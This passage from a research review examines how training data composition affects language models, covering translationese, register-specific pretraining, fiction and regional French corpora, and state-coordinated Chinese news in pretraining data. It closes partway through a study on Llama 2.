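| Members in no group | 2.40 | 2.00 | 21.7 | 25.2 |

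The social democrats, liberals and EPP had the best translations, and the radical left and the members in no group generally had the worst. The other models gave similar rankings. But the Borda count doesn't reflect the size of the differences, many of which were modest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between the best- and worst-translated groups ranged from 0.9 BLEU for translations into Romanian to 3.7 for translations into German.

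Lerner and Yvon checked whether the groups were just talking about different subjects. They used each speaker's parliamentary committee as a stand-in for topic and found that party still had a separate effect in most language pairs. But committee is a poor guide to topic. In their example, a member of the transport committee is speaking about freedom of the press. They also found a separate effect of party after controlling for the language of the original speech. They suggest training data and differences in topic as possible causes.

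Perplexity only partly matches the translation rankings. EFD had one of the lowest perplexities but middling translations, while the liberals had good translations and a fairly high perplexity. Across the eight groups, the correlation between perplexity and the COMET ranking was −0.52 for this model and ranged from −0.43 to −0.88 across the ten base and instruction-tuned models. With only eight groups, a correlation weaker than about −0.74 could easily arise by chance.

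The 2026 study also covers national party programmes and parliamentary debates. Models predict longer texts better per character, so Lerner and Yvon selected samples of similar length for each party. In party programmes in ten languages, social democratic parties were usually the easiest to predict and nationalist parties the hardest. In Portuguese parliamentary debates, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 521 bits to encode a text from the Socialist Party, 539 for the Communist Party and 592 for the far-right Chega, so distance from the centre does not fully explain the pattern.

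### Why a perplexity gap does not reveal its cause

Lerner and Yvon argue that a fair model should give every party's text the same perplexity, and infer that the differences originate in pretraining. The difficulty is that perplexity combines two quantities. If p is the distribution of a party's texts and q is the model's, the average number of bits the model needs is

E[−log₂ q(t)] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

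The first term, H(p), is how unpredictable the party's texts are even to a model that has learned them perfectly. The second, D(p ‖ q), is how much the model's imperfect knowledge of them adds, and only this term depends on training. Perplexities of 17.7 for the social democrats and 21.6 for the conservatives correspond to about 4.15 and 4.43 bits per token. This difference of less than 0.3 bits could come entirely from the first term if social democrats used more stock phrases or spoke more often about routine business. Court opinions are similarly easier to predict than Reddit comments.

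The main evidence that the pattern comes from pretraining is that base models and their instruction-tuned versions rank the groups almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 or higher. This suggests that instruction tuning hardly changed the pattern, but the rankings would also agree if some groups' speeches were easier to predict. Differences in predictability could also explain the similar results across model families and languages, since stock phrases often stay formulaic in translation.

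Nor does low perplexity amount to agreement. A model can predict a party's slogans accurately because it has read many articles criticising them.

Researchers would need to change what a model learns from, and measure its perplexity on the same text before and after, to attribute a difference to training. Chen and colleagues did this for register by fine-tuning their English news model on the Nunavut Hansard. Its perplexity on later debates fell from 29.7 to 8.1, and because the test text was the same, the fall must have come from the training. Lerner and Yvon could not make an equivalent comparison for political parties because they had no access to the training data of the models they tested.

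## Language models trained on translated text

Few languages have enough original text to train a large language model, so developers often add translations. They translate English web pages for pretraining and English conversations for fine-tuning. A model trained this way could pick up translationese and use it in all its writing, including text that has nothing to do with translation.

Researchers can check whether this happens by training some models on translations and others on original text, then testing them all on the same text.

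### English learned from 24 languages

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained models with 125 million parameters on web text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated into English from 24 languages, using one source language per model. For comparison, Kunz also trained a model on web text originally written in English. One set of models was trained on 100 megabytes of text each and another on a gigabyte each. Only 19 of the 24 languages had enough text for the larger size.

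With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on native English had a perplexity of 15.25 on native web text. The models trained on translations ranged from 20.96 for text translated from Swedish to 25.95 for text translated from Ukrainian. More data lowered every model's perplexity but did not close the gap. The perplexity of the model trained on translated Swedish was 32% above the native model's with 100 megabytes and 37% above it with a gigabyte.

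Translation probably explains only part of this gap. The test text came from the same collection as the native model's training text, whereas the other models learned from pages written for readers of other languages. On English news, travel guides and textbooks from Wikimedia sites, the model trained on the best translated source was only 8 to 13% behind, but no translated source matched native English on any of the tests.

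Kunz tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence contains an error. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. When trained on 100 megabytes of text, the native model scored about 67% and the others 63 to 68%. With a gigabyte, the native model scored about 75%, and the others ranged from 69.0% for Javanese to 74.4% for Swedish.

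Three properties of the translated corpora had different relationships with these results:

- **Lexical diversity** is the number of different words as a share of all words. It was 4.8% in the native corpus and 2.0 to 3.6% in the translated ones. With 100 megabytes, models trained on more varied translations had lower perplexity on the Wikimedia text (correlation −0.56). With a gigabyte, the relationship disappeared.
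- **Translation quality**, measured by testing Gemma on a separate set of translations, was the best predictor of perplexity at both sizes (−0.84 and −0.86). It did not predict grammar scores.
- **Similarity to English in sentence structure** had no relationship with grammar scores at 100 megabytes but a correlation of 0.61 at a gigabyte. The correlation between ranks was only 0.32, so a few languages may account for much of it. Tamil, which is very unlike English, had the second-best translated score.

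The corpora also differed in subject matter and noise, which Kunz did not control for, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of each property.

### Traces shared by related languages

Kunz then had each model predict the translations from every other source language. If two languages leave similar traces in English, a model trained on translations from one should predict translations from the other better.

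Perplexity tended to be lower when the two source languages were more similar in sentence structure, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25 across 322 pairings at 100 megabytes and −0.23 across 226 at a gigabyte. Similarity therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in perplexity. Each language appears in many pairings, so the result is less certain than the number of pairings suggests.

Koppel and Ordan's classifiers had already confused translations from related languages in Europarl, where the speeches all came from one parliament. On the web, related languages may also share subjects. The English translated from Telugu was unusually hard for most models to predict, and it contained nearly twice as many personal names as native English web text. Models trained on translations from Kannada and Tamil did better on it. Both languages are related to Telugu, but they are also spoken in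 neighbouring parts of India, and Kunz suggests that shared names and cultural vocabulary helped.

### Instruction tuning and idiomatic Swedish

Translated text can also affect a model that has already learned a language from native text. Kunz (2026) examined this in Swedish in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*. One model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the research centre AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text and then tuned to follow instructions, using English examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish. Kunz put a smaller model, with 135 million parameters, through a similar process.

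The tests again used pairs of sentences. Some pairs contrasted a real idiom with a slightly wrong version. Swedes compare "apples and pears", for example, so the wrong version had "apples and oranges", as in English. Other pairs came from a book about English influence on Swedish. One of its examples is *Låt oss ta en titt*, a literal translation of "Let us take a look". The book's author suggests *Kom så kollar vi* (roughly "Come on, let's check") instead. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better sentence, before and after instruction tuning.

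| Test | Small model, before | Small model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or missing words | 95.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Learners' mistakes in word choice | 85.6 | 80.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Idioms | 81.8 | 68.4 | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Idiomatic or translated phrasing | 69.4 | 50.0 | 82.1 | 59.7 |

The larger model lost most of its preference for idiomatic phrasing, though its grammar hardly changed. The small model lost the preference entirely. The last row is based on only 98 pairs for the small model and 134 for the large one, because Kunz kept only pairs of equal length in which the idiomatic version was clearly better. In the small models, the decline began early in tuning, so using fewer translated examples might not prevent it. The decline occurred even though Kunz had instructed the translating model to write idiomatic Swedish, and a check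 of 20 translated conversations found little obvious translationese.

The study did not include a model tuned on conversations originally written in Swedish, which are scarce, so some of the loss may come from instruction tuning itself. Kunz suggests that the formal, technical tone of the instruction data also moved the models away from idiomatic language, which is more common in speech.

Results for other models are mixed. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) uses pairs from the same book to compare models before and after their developers' instruction tuning. Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 71.1% to 59.9%, while EuroLLM 9B's rose from 61.3% to 65.4%. It is unclear how much translated Swedish either model's tuning data contained.

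Kunz and colleagues also built a set of 600 film and television subtitles, each with a machine translation and a more idiomatic human one. Given only the Swedish sentences, the instruction-tuned Gemma preferred the human version 58.3% of the time. When the prompt asked for a translation and included the English sentence, the figure fell to 48.7%. Adding five preceding lines of dialogue raised it to 57.0%. In the mixture formula, a request for a translation may increase the weight on translated text, although the English wording could also directly make a literal version more likely.

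### Over-literal translations and their training data

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from asking models to translate. Three expert translators marked unnatural phrases and sentence structures in language models' translations from English to Chinese and from German to English. On average, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones had such problems in more than a fifth of their text. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share with this many problems fell from 43% to 25%. Asking it for a natural style while translating did not reliably help. GPT-4 could evidently write more natural text than it produced when asked to translate.

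Li and colleagues suspected the example translations used in fine-tuning. They had the translators examine 500 examples from the training data of ALMA, a specialised translation model. That data came from older WMT test sets and another benchmark. More than a fifth of the text was unnatural in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones.

They then tried two remedies. In the first, they had GPT-4 polish the reference translations before fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on them. One German sentence describes a line of amplifiers that *warten mit einer Authentizität auf*, meaning that they offer authenticity. *Warten* on its own means "wait", and after ordinary fine-tuning Llama wrote that the amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". After training on polished references, it wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

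The translators ranked the outputs of three versions of Llama from 1 (best) to 3. For English to Chinese, the version trained on polished references had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 for a version trained on GPT-4's direct translations of the same sentences. Learning from GPT-4 therefore does not by itself explain the improvement. For German to English, the versions ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller. Because the models differed only in their reference translations, these results are good evidence that fine-tuning data affects how literally a model translates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other stages of training may also contribute.

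The second remedy was to remove the training examples whose translations had the highest perplexity according to Llama. Removing the worst 20% improved both naturalness and estimated translation quality, but removing too many harmed both. The evidence for naturalness is weaker here because naturalness was also measured by perplexity. In Li and colleagues' data, translations with higher perplexity tended to contain more unnatural text. But in the Swedish tests, models often gave the literal sentence the lower perplexity, so a perplexity filter could keep literal translations that the model has already learned to predict.

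### Measuring an English "accent" in French and Chinese

A model may show English influence even when it isn't asked to translate. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) had six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families write descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia subjects in English, French and Chinese. They compared these with Wikipedia's own descriptions in each language, using one measure for vocabulary and another for sentence structure. Both measures compare whole collections of text, because a phrase that looks normal once may look unnatural if it keeps recurring.

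The vocabulary measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If P gives the frequency of each word in the human text and Q its frequency in the model's, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

As in the perplexity equation for political parties, D is the number of extra bits needed when one distribution is used to predict text from another. The result is 0 if every word has the same frequency in both texts, and 1 if the texts have no words in common.

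For sentence structure, software turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on and labels it with its part of speech. A similarity score then counts matches between the words of two trees. Two words match at the first level if they are the same part of speech, at the second if their neighbours in the tree also match, and at the third if the match extends one step further. The final measure, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, combines the average similarities between sentences:

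MMD² = S(human, human) + S(model, model) − 2 · S(human, model)

Suppose that human sentences have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another on an invented scale, the model's sentences 0.7, and human sentences 0.5 to the model's. The discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.7 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.3. It would be zero if the two groups had the same mix of structures.

The table gives both measures as percentages. The human column compares separate samples of human text with each other.

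| Measure and language | Human | Closest model | Furthest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, English | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| Vocabulary, French | 24.3 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| Vocabulary, Chinese | 25.9 | 33.3 | 41.0 |
| Structure, English | 3.5 | 13.6 | 22.2 |
| Structure, French | 3.2 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Structure, Chinese | 2.9 | 10.3 | 23.3 |

The best vocabulary score from a model almost equalled the human score in English, but not in French or Chinese. The structural scores are not strictly comparable across languages, but the models also differed from human writers in English, so an English accent cannot explain the whole difference.

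Particular constructions are better evidence of English influence. Guo and colleagues counted sequences of a pronoun, an auxiliary and a verb, as in "he was named". In samples of 40,000 three-word sequences, they found 175 in native English, 10 in native Chinese and 56 in Llama 3.1's Chinese. However, these counts come from a few patterns that the researchers selected.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the accent comes from the dominance of English in training and from text translated from English, but they had no access to the models' training data. Qwen's developers are Chinese, yet Qwen 1.5 was the furthest from human Chinese on both measures. The researchers suspect that Qwen's use of machine-generated training text caused this.

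They also tried to reduce the accent with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to make a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. The preferred responses were human-written Chinese, and the rejected ones were the same texts translated into English and back. This lowered Llama 3.1's structural divergence on question answering from 12.2 to 9.4 but left its vocabulary score almost unchanged. The improvement is consistent with translation being part of the problem, though more exposure to human-written answers may also have helped.

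In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) looked for translationese more directly. They trained classifiers on human originals and human translations, then ran the classifiers on text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. The models' writing showed some translationese in all five languages tested, with more in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto than in English. Its presence in English suggests that the classifiers were also detecting general features of machine-written text.

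### Gains from 4.8 trillion translated tokens

Despite these effects, translated text can improve a model overall. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 155 million high-quality English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. They trained models with about 2 billion parameters on either these translations or HPLT 2.0, a collection of native web text. Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed about 28 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores that the native-text models reached after 100 billion. When both had trained on 100 billion tokens, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher than the native-text models.

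Translation itself may not have caused the gain. The English documents had passed a strict quality filter, and Idahl and colleagues say the better source text could explain the whole difference. Many of the benchmarks were also translated from English, and *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on translated data adapt to the quirks of translation, which raises their scores on benchmarks with the same quirks.

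Multiple-choice benchmarks may also miss unnatural writing. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three translation systems had nearly identical benchmark scores, even though people had rated one family of systems well above the other. Another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, rated the trained models' writing as more fluent when the translation system was better. It rated none of the models trained on translations as less fluent than those trained on native text. But human readers preferred the native-text models more often in five of six languages, all except Norwegian Bokmål. They made only 482 judgments, about half of them in Swedish.

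Norwegian allowed a fuller test because it has a large set of benchmarks that people created for that language. Models trained on native text were better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. They also had the better average across all 33 tasks. The models trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English benchmarks about common sense and elementary science. Their weakness on idioms resembles the Swedish results, but their lower quiz scores reflect missing knowledge, because English web pages contain little about Norway and better translation would not change that.

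Idahl and colleagues therefore recommend adding translations to native text rather than replacing native text with them. This is easier in Norwegian than in Maltese, which has little native text. They produced 178 billion tokens of translated Maltese, while the newest version of the native collection has about 1 billion. They have not tested whether the translations help in languages with so little native text.

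## Language models trained on one register at a time

Native web text is a mixture of registers. HPLT 2.0, the source of Idahl and colleagues' native text, contains news, recipes, advertisements, forum threads and song lyrics. It is hard to tell what each register contributes to the behaviour of a model trained on all of them together. Myntti and colleagues therefore trained separate English models on single registers from HPLT 2.0 and compared their abilities.

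### Sorting web pages by register

Trillions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so the experiment used a classifier that Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. They assembled 72,504 hand-labelled web documents in 16 languages, with two-thirds of the documents in English, and fine-tuned a pretrained multilingual model to predict the labels. The labelling scheme follows the linguist Douglas Biber's approach to register and has nine main registers and 16 subregisters. For example, news reports are a subregister of narrative, and recipes are a subregister of how-to text.

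The classifier scores each label separately, so a page can receive several labels or none. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) applied it to HPLT 2.0 in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*. Of the English data, 27.1% was informational description (such as wikis), 18.1% was narrative and 1.8% was how-to text. 23.6% had more than one main label.

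Across all 25 labels, the classifier had an F1 score of about 0.77, and no change of model or settings raised it much above 0.80. When Henriksson and colleagues removed documents with uncertain labels, the score rose above 0.90, so they attribute the limit mainly to ambiguous web pages. Even among human annotators using an earlier, more detailed version of the scheme, at least three of four agreed on only 69% of English pages. Each single-register corpus therefore contains some text from other registers, which probably makes the models more alike than they would be with perfect labels.

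### Scores on nine benchmarks

Myntti and colleagues used a deduplicated but otherwise lightly cleaned version of HPLT 2.0, because cleaning rules might remove more of some registers than of others. They trained each 1.71-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, using the same settings. Besides the main registers, they tested two subregisters and a hybrid set of pages labelled both how-to and informational description.

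Every model was then tested on nine multiple-choice benchmarks without example questions. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, SIQA social situations, and CommonsenseQA general knowledge of the world. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies what a pronoun refers to. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain science exam questions, OpenBookQA requires several steps of reasoning, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from anatomy to US politics.

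The table gives two average scores as percentages. The first, which Myntti and colleagues use, counts each benchmark equally. The second, the testing software's own average, counts every MMLU subject as a separate benchmark. Guessing would score about 31% on the first and 26% on the second.

| Trained on | Nine benchmarks equally | Each MMLU subject separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid: how-to and informational | 46.5 | 31.5 |
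| Unfiltered text | 45.7 | 32.8 |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| Opinion | 44.7 | 31.8 |
| How-to | 44.7 | 29.4 |
| Narrative | 44.1 | 29.7 |
| Informational description | 43.7 | 33.4 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 | 29.8 |
| Spoken | 42.2 | 30.4 |
| News | 41.8 | 30.5 |
| Informational persuasion (advertising) | 39.3 | 27.7 |
| Machine-translated | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| Lyrical | 35.8 | 27.1 |

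Unfiltered text scored higher than each individual register on the first average, but lower than the hybrid pages. Two results surprised the researchers. News, which developers tend to regard as good training text, scored lower than discussion forums. Opinion, which includes reviews, blogs and sermons, did as well as how-to text.

In the second average, informational description comes first, ahead of unfiltered text and even the mixtures described below. How-to text falls close to the bottom, and news overtakes narrative. Myntti and colleagues had a good reason to count the benchmarks equally, since MMLU would otherwise make up most of the average. But the claim that unfiltered text beats any single register depends on this equal weighting.

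The individual benchmarks explain the reversal. The how-to model was among the best on PIQA and HellaSwag and among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The two averages imply that it scored about 27% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, compared with about 32% for the informational description model. The informational model also led on both sets of science questions but was mediocre or poor on the other benchmarks. The opinion model did well on WinoGrande, SIQA and CommonsenseQA.

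Training on narrative helped with social reasoning and pronouns, but the narrative model scored close to chance on the harder science questions. The gain in social reasoning was small, as even the models that improved most on SIQA, narrative and hybrid, each gained only about 3 percentage points over the whole of training.

### Mixtures of registers

Myntti and colleagues then combined registers that had done well on different benchmarks, again training on 100 billion tokens. A model trained on equal parts of hybrid pages, how-to text and descriptions scored 46.6% on the first average. Adding an equal part of opinion raised this to 47.5%, the best result in the study. A model trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered web dataset, scored 46.6%.

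Adding narrative as a fifth part lowered the score slightly, to 47.2%, and adding discussion as a sixth lowered it to 46.4%. Discussion itself may not have been harmful, since each new register also reduced the share of the others.

These small differences should be treated with caution, because the researchers trained only one model on each dataset and a second run might have changed the order. They also chose the ingredients by their scores on the same nine benchmarks they used to judge the mixtures. They report a "huge drop" on MMLU when they left out opinion or added narrative, but the two averages imply a difference of only about one percentage point. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap of more than 10 points between the best and worst rows of the table.

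### Topic, quality and repetition

These corpora differ in topic as well as register. News articles are often about politics, business and science, and Myntti and colleagues suggest that this is why the news model beat the narrative model on MMLU. If so, the benefit comes from the topics rather than the way journalists write.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing, which are close to registers. The two sets of labels were only weakly related. Their normalised mutual information was about 0.10, on a scale from 0 for independent labels to 1 for labels that determine each other.

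The researchers then changed the proportions of topics and formats to suit MMLU and HellaSwag, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the new mixes. Adjusting the topics raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 53.7%, adjusting the formats raised it to 53.4%, and adjusting both raised it to 54.6%. Format therefore seems to have an effect of its own. The mix predicted to work best for MMLU contained much more science and academic writing, while the one for HellaSwag contained more tutorials and more text about hobbies and fashion. This agrees with the how-to model's uneven results.

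Quality is harder to separate from register. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps pages with educational value, raised the same average to 54.2%. Wettig and colleagues obtained 84% of that gain by matching only the filter's proportions of topics and formats and choosing pages at random within each category. Much of the apparent effect of quality therefore came from a different mix of text. The same procedure recovered only 35% of the gain from another filter, DCLM-fasttext, so the choice of pages within a category can matter too. Myntti and colleagues did not measure writing quality, so poor writing could partly explain the low scores for advertising and machine-translated pages.

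Repetition probably matters less. HPLT 2.0 had only 20 billion tokens of lyrical text and 32 billion of spoken text, so the lyrical model was trained on each document about five times and the spoken model about three times. Myntti and colleagues cite evidence that up to four repetitions do little harm, and the lyrical model was already doing badly on its first pass through the data. They also acknowledge that benchmark questions may have leaked onto the web. If the classifier put most of the leaked pages into one register, the model trained on that register would have an unfair advantage.

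### News and fiction in Norwegian models

News did much better in a Norwegian experiment. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a 40-billion-word corpus that excluded most copyrighted books and newspapers. They then continued pretraining copies of it on different kinds of publishers' text. Newspapers raised the average score by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%.

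The gain from newspapers came from two of the nine skills tested, command of Norwegian and translation. Scores on the other seven fell slightly overall. Most of the English benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so a news corpus could improve a model's language without raising its scores on them much. The Norwegian model was also trained on mixed text before the extra newspapers, whereas Myntti and colleagues' model was trained only on news. Since the Norwegian comparison model received no extra training, some of the gain may come from longer training rather than from the newspapers.

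### Abilities and behavioural tendencies

As with the models trained on translations, multiple-choice tests don't measure much of how these models write or what they assume. A model trained on advertising might praise every product it describes without scoring any lower on MMLU, and these benchmarks would not detect attitudes a model had learned from stories about AI. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of their tests measures poetic ability, which might be the only strength of a model trained on lyrics. They did not analyse the models' writing, so their study is good evidence that register affects abilities but provides little evidence about its effect on style and stance.

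De la Rosa and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring tendencies. One of their nine scores combines tests of social bias with questions about common misconceptions. It fell from 53.5 to 48.0 after training on either newspapers or fiction, and rose to 56.5 after training on nonfiction books. Because the score merges fairness and truthfulness, it is unclear which changed. Fiction raised a combined measure of varied vocabulary and readability from 59.7 to 64.3, though it lowered the overall average.

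Later training may reduce such differences. In the same project, a model pretrained with publishers' books and newspapers clearly outperformed one pretrained without them, but the gap shrank by about half after the researchers fine-tuned both on nearly 5,000 instructions.

### How fiction changes predictions in Wikipedia

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, looked at individual words. They trained two versions of BERT, a model that learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. One learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. The researchers then hid words in 100,000 passages from Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen.

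The Wikipedia-only model guessed 65% of the hidden words correctly and the mixed model 63%, which is unsurprising because the mixed model had seen less Wikipedia text. But the mixed model was consistently better on a few dozen words, most of them common in novels, such as "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "eyes", "could", "something" and "really". The names "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it did worst relative to the Wikipedia-only model.

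Roland and So conclude that fiction improved the model's ability to keep track of people through a text, since a pronoun refers to someone already introduced. A simpler explanation is that novels supplied many more examples of pronouns. Either way, training on one genre improved the model's predictions for some words in another genre and worsened them for others, but an overall accuracy score would show only the small loss.

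The exact list of words is less reliable. It includes "scorer" and the signs for euros and pounds, which exposure to novels does not easily explain. The researchers' statistical test allowed for the large number of words compared. However, they trained only one pair of models, and another pair might produce a somewhat different list.

They also had the models generate sentences by repeatedly hiding and replacing words. The Wikipedia-only model wrote about elections, chart positions and hockey fixtures. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions. Fiction therefore shaped about three-quarters of the mixed model's output, though it made up only a quarter of the training words. The sample had only 50 sentences, and part of the excess may come from the generation method or from shorter sentences in novels. Still,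 the result again suggests that a source's share of the corpus is a poor guide to its share of the output.

### Formal and informal Québec French

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) found that models learned Québec's regional expressions better from formal text than from informal text. They continued the pretraining of nine models from the Llama, Qwen and CroissantLLM families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 30 million tokens of formal text (public-domain literature, encyclopedia articles and news) and another on 30 million tokens of informal text (mostly web forums, with some social media posts, comments and transcribed speech).

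The models then had to choose the right definition from ten options for each of 4,633 Québec expressions and 4,938 standard French ones. The table gives the average change in F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, across the nine models.

| Extra training | Québec expressions | Standard French expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Québec text | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Informal Québec text | −4.0 | +5.0 |

Training on informal text from Québec made eight of the nine models worse at Québec expressions and all nine better at standard ones. The two tests have the same format, so a general change in multiple-choice ability can't explain these opposite results. Training on formal text hardly changed the standard scores on average, although Khan and colleagues say it had "the exact opposite" effect. Most of its benefit for Québec expressions came from one model, CroissantLLM, whose score rose from 27.5 to 35.7.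 The two models with the highest starting scores got slightly worse.

Further tests on CroissantLLM suggest that the gain did not come from formality. Training on a sample of the full corpus, both formal and informal, gave a score of 33.7. When the researchers left out the literature but kept the amount of training the same, the model scored 28.3, close to its score before the training. Leaving out the encyclopedia articles, which are just as formal and twice as plentiful, made no difference. Khan and colleagues suspect that older literary works contain the traditional expressions in the test, while modern forum posts rarely do. Doubling an even mixture of formal and informal text to 60 million tokens also had little effect, raising the score by only 0.1.

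The labels "formal" and "informal" were therefore too broad to show which source mattered. The test also covers only understanding, so a model trained on forum posts might still write more like a Québécois speaker. Because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, more extensive training might have a larger effect.

The extra training hurt reading comprehension. CroissantLLM's score on 178 yes-or-no questions about French passages fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text, and to 40.8 after training on an even mixture of formal and informal text. When standard French replaced half of that mixture, the model scored 50.1 and kept its gain on Québec expressions.

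## State-coordinated news in pretraining data

The benchmarks Myntti and colleagues used could not measure whether their news-trained model had also adopted the views in its articles. An ordinary news corpus contains many views, but in China the central government scripts some articles and directs newspapers to print them. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether such text makes language models more favourable to the government.

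The paper consists of six studies and uses the term *state-coordinated media* for news that the state scripts or curates. The researchers acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

### State-coordinated text in CulturaX

The first study looked for state-coordinated text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. The researchers compared these documents with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

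To measure overlap, they counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated the *cosine similarity* between the counts:

cos(a, b) = Σ_i a_i b_i / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here a_i and b_i are the numbers of times that sequence i occurs in the two documents, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If each document contains 500 different sequences, once each, and they share 100, the similarity is 0.2. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold. One judged that in 86% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%.

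About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. It was highest for documents about plenums of the party's Central Committee, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the paper's companion website. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. These rates are rough estimates of p(g | x) in the mixture formula.

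Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded government websites would keep most of the matching documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the official article, and the researchers think standard official wording has spread across the Chinese web.

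Waight and colleagues point out that the matches are about 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because it counts state-coordinated text found on any website, but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia itself. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, it matched 0.13% of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

### Completing phrases from memory

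Companies rarely disclose what their commercial models were trained on, so the second study tested whether the models could complete state-coordinated phrases from memory. The researchers used a regression to select the 1,000 sequences of 20 words most characteristic of the state-coordinated collections and the 1,000 most characteristic of other CulturaX documents. They gave each model the first ten words of a sequence and compared its continuation with the real one.

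The researchers measured memorisation by *normalised edit distance*, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. They counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. A 20-character continuation with seven wrong characters would have a distance of 0.35, so it would count as memorised.

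Five models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general web phrases. A stricter limit of 0.2 roughly halved the rate for state-coordinated phrases.

Official slogans might simply be easy to guess. To check this, the researchers looked up the ten-word openings in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents and calculated the entropy of what followed:

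H = −Σ_i p(x_i) log p(x_i)

Here p(x_i) is the share of an opening's occurrences that continue with x_i. The entropy is zero if an opening always continues the same way. That was true of 44% of the general web openings, which included standard disclaimers about reprinted articles, but only 6% of the state-coordinated ones. The state-coordinated phrases were therefore harder to guess, but the models still completed them at least as often as the general web phrases.

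The researchers also took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. For 37 of these passages, at least one model could complete the text. One was Xi's message of condolence to the president of Lebanon after the Beirut explosion of 2020. Such messages follow a template, so a model could come close to the wording without having seen this one, but only if it had learned the template from similar official text. The phrase tests are good evidence that commercial models trained on state-coordinated text. They do not show that the text changed the models' answers to political questions, because a model can memorise a slogan without its answers changing.

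### Three kinds of Chinese text in Llama 2

In the third study, the researchers changed what a model learned by continuing the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. Training large models from scratch with and without state-coordinated text would have been too expensive. They trained separate copies on three Chinese corpora and saved each copy after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. They then fine-tuned every saved version on the same 6,706 instructions, most of them in English, so that it could answer questions.

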